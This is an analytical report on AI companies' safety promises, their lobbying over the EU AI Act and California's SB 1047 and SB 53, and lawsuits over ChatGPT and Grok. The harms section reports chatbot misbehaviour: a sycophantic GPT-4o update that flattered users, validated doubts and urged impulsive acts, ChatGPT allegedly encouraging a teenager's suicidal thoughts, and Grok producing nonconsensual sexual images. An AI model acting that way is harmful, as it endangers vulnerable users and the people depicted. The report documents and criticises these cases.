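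Such clauses make sense for each company separately, but together they can lower everyone's standards. Stelling and colleagues see the same danger in frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. If three companies each promise to run a strict test unless a rival skips it, and one of them skips it, the other two can skip it too without breaking their word.

### Whether a promise that can be rewritten is worth anything

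The critics have a strong case under Spence's theory of costly signals. A careless company could have published Anthropic's 2023 policy, received credit for it for more than two years and withdrawn the promise to stop before it had to pause. The promise therefore gave outsiders little evidence of what Anthropic would do when stopping became expensive.

The counterargument is that a company can't quietly drop a promise it has published, so retreating damages its reputation. When Anthropic retreated, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had dialled back its safety commitments, and the institute's panel criticised it by name. They could do so because the 2023 policy specified both a condition and an action, and because Anthropic keeps a log of its changes. Stelling and colleagues found that when companies revise a framework without such a log or a justification, outsiders can't easily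 tell sensible adaptation from weakening. Even Anthropic's log has become less detailed. It lists the changes of 2024 and 2025 one by one, but has only two sentences and a link for version 3.0.

It is less clear that the retreat did Anthropic much harm. Its overall grade from the institute was C+ both in the winter before the change and in the summer after it, and its framework still received the best mark of the nine. The panel had reasons for that mark, since what remained of the framework was more detailed than anything Anthropic's rivals had published. But if a company can withdraw its best-known promise without losing its reputation, its concern for that reputation is a weak guarantee that it will keep the next one. The risk of being caught also falls mainly on companies that make precise promises. Nobody can catch a company breaking a promise to pause "as appropriate", so a company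 that fears embarrassment does best to be vague from the start.

Such a promise can still do some good inside the company. Anthropic says its policy forced it to do difficult safety work, and by 2026 it had level 3 protections in operation, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders can't tell how much of this Anthropic would have done without the policy. A published target seems most useful when a company can meet it without falling behind its competitors.

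The threat of penalties from an outside body would discourage companies from backing out of their safety promises, but it would also change what they are willing to put in writing. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, which gives each company one more reason to commit to as little as possible in that document.

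## Companies and the writing of safety laws in California and Europe

The companies that California can now fine helped shape the law, and some had asked for regulation long before it passed. On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee and called regulation of AI "essential" (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He wanted developers of the most powerful models to test them before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results. To make sure they did, he suggested the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability.

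In his written testimony, Altman didn't specify the threshold or name an agency to issue the licences, so his request committed OpenAI to very little. Senators still liked it. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

OpenAI had been much less keen on strict rules in Brussels, where the European Union was drafting its AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on records that *Time* magazine obtained from the European Commission. The draft law imposed its heaviest duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on "high-risk" systems. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that this category would include general-purpose systems. In September the company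 followed up with a seven-page white paper, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though customers might put it to high-risk uses.

In the white paper, OpenAI also asked legislators to scrap an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It wanted to be able to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment, and it wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The version of the law that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties. OpenAI told *Time* that it had supported this category. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained to Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but refused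 when someone proposed to make those measures the legal minimum.

A company can consistently want licences for dangerous future models and light rules for GPT-3. OpenAI also wrote the white paper eight months before the Senate hearing, when ChatGPT did not yet exist. Google and Microsoft had lobbied along similar lines, so nobody can say how much OpenAI influenced the result. Altman's remarks in London in May 2023 are harder to reconcile with his Senate testimony that month. He told reporters that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the warning.

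### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. As a California State Assembly committee described it, a developer would have to set up a safety programme before training such a model, then assess the trained model's risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. The tests would cover attacks on infrastructure and help with weapons of mass destruction, according to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*. Developers would also need a way to switch off the models they controlled. The bill would protect whistleblowers, require large cloud providers to check who their customers were, and set up a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee these rules.

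In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Senator Scott Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce used the same commitments to argue against it. The Chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that many coalition members had signed the White House commitments because they favoured a national approach, and asked for a "no" vote. The coalition was using voluntary promises to forestall a law, and those promises were due to lapse once a law took their place.

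Google warned in a letter quoted by LAist that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta gave a similar warning, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Meta's five-page letter of June 2024 objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had a point, since no accepted benchmarks existed for the tests in the bill. But it had promised in Seoul the month before to set its own danger thresholds, so it must have thought the task possible and objected to having the state enforce the result.

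Meta also had more to lose than some of its rivals. It publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and it cannot monitor or switch off copies on other people's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic can do both because they keep their best models on their own or their partners' servers. A duty to prevent misuse therefore costs Meta more, the situation Salop and Scheffman described in their work on raising rivals' costs. Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about open-source innovation (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024).

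OpenAI opposed the bill on different grounds. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that it supported the intent behind some provisions, but that rules for frontier models belonged to the federal government. It argued that state agencies lacked the expertise to deal with biological or nuclear threats, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic reported in *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was a little unfair, because OpenAI had objected to giving the Attorney General and a state board enforcement duties on matters of national security.

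Altman had also made his 2023 proposal to the federal government, so OpenAI had not simply changed sides. But it asked for much less in the letter. OpenAI listed three federal bills it supported. One would back the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that studied and tested models, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would pay for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would require a licence or a test before release.

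### The amendments that Anthropic won

Anthropic did not endorse the original bill, but it told the Assembly on 23 July that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). It wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it wanted the law to rely on deterrence instead of what it called prescriptive enforcement before any harm. Under its proposal, each developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could intervene mainly over dishonesty or a failure to follow the plan. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if a criminal had misused the model.

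Anthropic based the argument on its own experience. Its executives had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that officials who had never built a frontier model would probably do worse, and could lock the industry into poor practices. It also argued that AI developers, unlike laptop makers, should answer for misuse because they can train their products to refuse to help plan an attack.

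Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, described the changes in an overview, and Anthropic described them in a second letter. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the results.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, let the state act only on a missing or ignored safety plan, false statements or imminent danger | Limited fines to violations that cause harm or imminent risk; the Attorney General could still ask a court to intervene earlier |
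| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved its main powers to an existing agency, which would also write binding rules for auditors |
| Make the quality of the safety plan count when a court decides whether a developer took reasonable care | Did so |
| Stop requiring developers to specify all their tests before training | Required a record of the tests before release instead |
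| Remove the penalty for perjury | Removed it |
| Remove a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Removed it |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | Kept the short deadline |

Start-ups and academics had also asked for some of these changes, as Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities or open-source developers. Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if it got every change it wanted. On 21 August it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the new text "likely outweigh its costs", but it said it was not certain of this and did not endorse the bill outright (Anthropic, 2024).

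Anthropic had used its reputation for safety to weaken a safety bill. It was also the only one of the four to tell the governor that the bill would probably do more good than harm, which made it easier to defend the bill against the claim that no serious developer could accept it. Either the July letter or the August letter, read alone, would give an outsider the wrong idea of Anthropic.

### The veto

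SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models according to their cost and size. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security, and that it would hold a large model to strict standards even for trivial tasks. Microsoft and Google had argued similarly in Brussels that the heaviest duties should fall on whoever put a model to a risky use.

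Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Opponents got the veto they wanted, but his stated reasons matched only part of what they had asked for. His objection to size thresholds, taken literally, implied that a law should cover more companies.

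### SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend something better, and Wiener turned their advice into Senate Bill 53. By then, federal politics had moved away from regulation. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not leave American AI "slowed down" (Fortune, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law.

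| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train | Those whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations; full duties only with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required, along with reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Required and published; the developer sets its own thresholds |
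| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Means of shutting a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, covering their assessment of catastrophic risk and any part outside evaluators played in it. A system card can serve as this report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries matter because a company can run a powerful model in its own laboratory for months before customers see it.

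Legislators softened the bill until late in the process. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, notes that earlier proposals included outside audits and a "kill switch". A California State Assembly committee analysis lists other concessions. Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm, smaller developers file a simpler report, and the top fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

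Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the final votes. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed the bill, which let their members stay quiet. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI and Meta welcomed it in mild terms.

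SB 53 looks much like the law Anthropic asked for in July 2024. The developer writes the plan, and the state punishes it for failing to publish the plan, ignoring it or lying about it. SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal also share the 15-day deadline. But SB 53 omits the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In its August letter, Anthropic had warned Newsom that, with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 adds a modest fine to that incentive, but a company can still satisfy the law with a weak plan, as long as it follows the plan.

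### When a safety claim can break the law

Before 2026, a developer that exaggerated its precautions risked embarrassment and perhaps a suit under general laws against deceiving customers or investors. SB 53 forbids a large developer to make any "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its own framework. The law firm ZwillGen notes that part of the ban also covers smaller frontier developers. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine for a violation.

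Suppose a company's framework commits it to having outsiders test, before each release, whether the model can help with biological weapons. If the company skips the test, it has failed to follow its framework. If it then writes in the system card that it followed the framework, it has also made a false statement. An employee who knows what happened can report it with protection from retaliation, so the company's safety messaging then consists of factual claims that employees can contradict.

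The ban applies both to a company that hides a real danger and to one that invents a catastrophic danger in its own model to impress legislators or investors. Legislators exempted a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exemption, hardly any company could publish a forecast about a technology that nobody fully understands. The exemption also means that the state must show more than that a company was wrong.

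One objection raised in the discussion of a LessWrong post, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that the law gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't go completely silent, because the law requires them to publish a framework and reports. The objection is stronger for interviews, essays and blog posts, where executives have often been franker than in official documents. Companies can also keep voluntary commitments out of the framework that the state enforces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. It can then promise more in the policy than in the framework, although the ban on false statements still covers what it claims about its conduct.

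The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model that OpenAI had treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project argued that this required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its operators, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it had no sign that this model could, and was confident that it had complied. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

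OpenAI had written the disputed sentence and now interpreted it in its own favour. Its staff may always have intended that reading, but a customer or legislator who read the framework before the release could reasonably have expected something else. The good-faith exemption concerns what a company says, so it would help OpenAI more against a charge of making false statements than against a charge of not following the framework. If the state won, the fine for one violation would be at most $1 million, less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. An official finding that a developer had misled the public would probably hurt more, since customers and investors could act on it.

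### Sacks, Anthropic and the revenue threshold

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay on why he was optimistic about AI and also afraid of it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, answered on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had no interest in harming start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He noted that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and said Anthropic would prefer a single national standard.

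The threshold mostly supports Amodei, and most start-ups don't train frontier models anyway. The exemption is only partial, though, because a low-revenue start-up that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must still publish the simpler report and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, but few start-ups could have spent $100 million on training one model. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) nevertheless told Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" and hinder investment. Its better argument was that start-ups building on other companies' open models would suffer if Meta stopped releasing such models.

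SB 53's threshold doesn't show whether Anthropic, which already published most of what the law requires, wanted to burden its large rivals. But complying costs a company like Meta or xAI far too little to change who wins the AI race.

Anthropic's 2024 requests also fit the theory of regulatory capture poorly. A company that hoped to control a regulator would want one to exist, but Anthropic asked California to drop the planned agency, reduce the state's powers and make it easier to raise the size threshold so that fewer models would be covered. Of frontier developers' proposals in these years, Altman's 2023 licensing proposal comes closest to what Sacks described, because a licensing office could have kept newcomers out.

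Sacks's complaint about fear is harder to test, because a frightening claim can be sincere, true and useful to the company. One test of sincerity is whether the company makes claims that events could prove wrong. In August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse of AI in areas such as cyberattacks and biology might become possible in as little as one to three years. A dated forecast like this is a better guide to sincerity than general warnings of danger. Sacks also had his own interests to defend. He belonged to an administration that wanted a federal override of state AI laws, and attacking the best-known corporate supporter of SB 53 served that aim.

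### Europe's code of practice

The AI Act became law in 2024 with separate duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. That threshold is a tenth of California's and does not depend on revenue, so it also covers smaller developers.

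These duties are broad, and in July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers of models with systemic risk need the last chapter.

The code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act. A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and said it would treat those that had not fully implemented the code in the first year as acting in good faith. A company that refuses to sign must prove compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information. Signing is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful, because a careless company would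 want the same advantages.

| Company | Decision in summer 2025 | Its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | The code advances transparency and safety |
| OpenAI | Signed | The code offers a workable route to compliance and to wider use of AI in Europe |
| Google | Signed | It hoped to give Europeans access to good AI tools, but feared slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets and departures from copyright law |
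| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | The rest would harm innovation, and the copyright chapter overreached |
| Meta | Refused | The code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act |

Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed too, and the first list of signatories had more than two dozen names. xAI, which had one of the worst grades in the *AI Safety Index*, accepted the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter, which suggests that it expected the safety duties to be less of a burden. Mistral could sign without having published a safety framework, because the code requires companies to send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and to publish at most a summary, and only where safety calls for it. European officials can therefore judge a plan that the public may never see, whereas California makes plans public but gives no official the job of judging whether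 they are good enough.

OpenAI proposed that California accept the European code in place of its own requirements. This would have spared companies some duplicate work, which is a fair aim, but it would also have left Californians with less information to read. The legislature allowed federal standards, but not the European code, to replace SB 53's incident reports.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta has the same duties as the code's signatories but can't rely on the code to show that it complies. The AI Office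 can make requests and hold discussions with companies in confidence, so outsiders may learn little about how it uses these powers until it orders a change or imposes a fine.

The Commission now has much of the authority that the companies resisted in California, where OpenAI objected to state enforcement, Meta to official standards, and Anthropic to letting officials decide in advance what counts as safe. Most of them signed the European code anyway. By then the Act bound them whether they signed or not, and the code at least let them influence the details. A company's acceptance of rules after a law has passed is therefore poor evidence that it would have supported them beforehand. The letters to Sacramento and the white paper in Brussels are better evidence, because the companies wrote them while they could still hope to change the legislation.

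## Harm to chatbot users and the companies' response

SB 53 and the European code deal mostly with disasters that have not happened yet. But OpenAI and xAI have already faced lawsuits and official inquiries over products in everyday use, OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable and teenage users and xAI over Grok's sexualised images. Critics have cases like these in mind when they say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm.

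### ChatGPT and people in distress

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a fault called sycophancy, and within three days OpenAI began to withdraw the update. In a review on 2 May, the company acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to reward agreement. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because it did well in tests and with the users who tried it, a decision the company later called wrong.

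Withdrawing the update only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the most serious complaint concerned conversations from before the update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests to release GPT-4o ahead of a Google product.

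OpenAI wrote the same day that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. In court that November, it denied causing the death. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The second argument doesn't refute the parents' account, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still go along with a despairing user late in a long conversation.

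| Date | Step | Time since the Raine suit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue; OpenAI admits the weakness in long conversations and says parental controls will come soon | Same day |
| 2 September | OpenAI promises the controls within a month | 7 days |
| 5 September | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI about child safety | 10 days |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, orders OpenAI, xAI and five other companies to explain how they protect children | 16 days |
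| 29 September | OpenAI launches parental controls | 34 days |
| 13 October | California enacts a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users | 48 days |
| 6 November | Seven more families and users sue OpenAI in California | 72 days |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI starts to estimate users' ages and apply teenage settings automatically | 147 days |
| 14 October | Eight states sue OpenAI | 414 days |

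OpenAI promised parental controls before any of these officials intervened, so the lawsuit and its publicity seem to have prompted the promise. The officials may have kept the company to its timetable. California and Delaware had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed their attorneys general not to oppose a restructuring of its business. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in late October, with conditions on safety oversight.

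The controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice. OpenAI can also alert the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. A teenager can avoid the controls by refusing the link or opening another account. Age estimation partly addresses this, but OpenAI introduced it almost five months after the suit.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure measures how many people turn to ChatGPT in a crisis, and some may have received good advice. A court has the much harder task of deciding whether the chatbot's replies changed what happened to one person.

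Plaintiffs now allege a wider range of harm. In July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder claimed that ChatGPT had worsened his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept their daughter alive. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

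*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints from 13 and 14 October. Eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, who worked together but sued separately. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent.

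The states argue that OpenAI falsely presented itself as safe. They cite its largely abandoned non-profit status, the age ratings it gave its app, and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The pledge was voluntary, but OpenAI's failure to keep it may help the states show that the company misled people.

The states have yet to prove any of this. Florida brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts are due to consider many of the same claims in parallel. California courts have grouped many of the private cases into one coordinated proceeding.

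### Grok and the image editor

xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, promoted Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. It launched an image editor on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). Grok is built into X, Musk's social network, so a user could take a stranger's photo from a post, have Grok undress the person and publish the result in the same place.

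The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X within days, including 23,000 of children (The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026). The group extrapolated these figures from a sample. It counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so not every image was illegal.

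In early January, X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The warning, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), put the responsibility on users. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin.

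The company first changed the product on 9 January, when it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. It argued that this would keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. Five days later, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users, including subscribers. In a statement quoted by DW, it also said it would stop Grok on X from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

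| Date | Step | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | xAI launches the image editor | 0 |
| 2 January 2026 | Paris prosecutors add the images to an existing inquiry into X | 4 |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain | 7 |
| 9 January | xAI limits image generation on X to subscribers | 11 |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok | 12 and 13 |
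| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 14 |
| 14 January | California announces an investigation; hours later X announces the wider block | 16 |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | 28 |
| 3 February | French police search X's Paris office; Britain's data protection regulator opens its own inquiry | 36 |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court bans Grok from undressing people without consent | 87 |
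| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue | 329 |

The company responded to users' complaints by warning other users, and made both changes to the product after officials acted. It introduced the subscriber limit on the day of Ofcom's deadline and the wider block within hours of California's announcement. Nobody outside the company can say which government influenced it most, because several acted in the same week and American lawmakers were also asking Apple and Google to remove the apps.

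The block did not end the problem. On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that it wasn't yet working. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok would still make sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented. Virginia alleges that X's January statements were deceptive because people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website.

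### What the official actions have cost

The Dutch court imposed the clearest penalty, at the request of Offlimits, a charity that runs a centre against online sexual abuse. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits went to court because it found regulators too slow. The judge threatened each of three companies with a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeyed the ban. PPC Land reports a cap of €10 million per company, which a company would reach after 100 days. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban in effect applies worldwide, since Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives.

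Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom had made no findings about the images when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. It had discovered that some users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X, and X fixed this at once. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case to focus on illegal content.

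The European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, more than ten months after it opened its case. Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) notes that the Commission had fined X €120 million shortly before the episode, but for breaking transparency rules. In France, Musk ignored a summons for questioning on 20 April. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), investigating judges took over the case in May, and prosecutors want them to place Musk and three companies under formal investigation. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, plus any illegal profits.

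### Why officials could use existing law

Consumer law bans misleading claims about any product, so the American states could sue without an AI law. A private suit over a death involves a specific victim and product, and often a full record of the conversation. Many countries already prohibited sexual images of children, and the Netherlands also banned nonconsensual nude deepfakes.

Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act require platforms to assess risks before harm occurs. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says it will examine whether X broke a duty to send it a risk report before adding Grok's features. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the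 spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk.

These laws are much less useful against a catastrophe. Nobody can sue over a weapon that a model might help to build next year, and after a disaster the damage could exceed anything a company could pay. The company also holds the evidence of danger, often before the model has any customers. This is why California and the EU had to create separate rules requiring companies to assess and report catastrophic risks in advance.

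Existing law had gaps even for the harm Grok had already caused. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other and what appears in search results, but a picture made in a private chat generally falls outside it unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the main duty is to check users' ages. On 6 February Britain made it a crime to create or request intimate images of someone without their consent. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether new bans will help much unless officials vigorously enforce the old ones.

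### Growth targets and user safety

The states suing OpenAI and xAI blame the pursuit of growth. The eight attorneys general allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to keep people engaged and dependent. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says xAI removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product". He alleges that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" for these companies (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

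OpenAI's own account of the April 2025 update is better evidence of a conflict than the lawsuits, because the company described how pleasing users had made the model worse. Later events also suggest a conflict. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the older model for subscribers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. *The New York Times* reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

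OpenAI replies that it doesn't try to hold people's attention and judges ChatGPT by whether it helps them. Subscriptions make this somewhat more plausible, since a subscriber who talks all night pays no more than one who asks a single question. But advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026, gives the company a reason to encourage long use. Altman has also argued that tight restrictions make the product less useful to the many adults who are not in distress. Such restrictions do hurt users as well as the company, but that is a weak argument against stricter settings for children.

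SpaceX Super Intelligence blames "bad actors" and says it tightened its protections promptly. In July, when it was still called xAI, it sued a 67-year-old user in Texas over sexual deepfakes, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). Users did make the requests, but Virginia argues that most major developers had already designed their products to refuse them. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. If that is right, xAI chose to spend very little on preventing abuse.

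SpaceX was more candid with investors. Before listing its shares, it warned them that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. It had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about the images. A Dutch penalty capped at €10 million was a small incentive for a company that could set aside that much to build a safer product.

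## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

xAI got into trouble with governments for putting too few limits on Grok. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business in 2026 for refusing to remove two limits on Claude. The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. Like other court papers, it calls the Pentagon the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

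### From a contract clause to a ban

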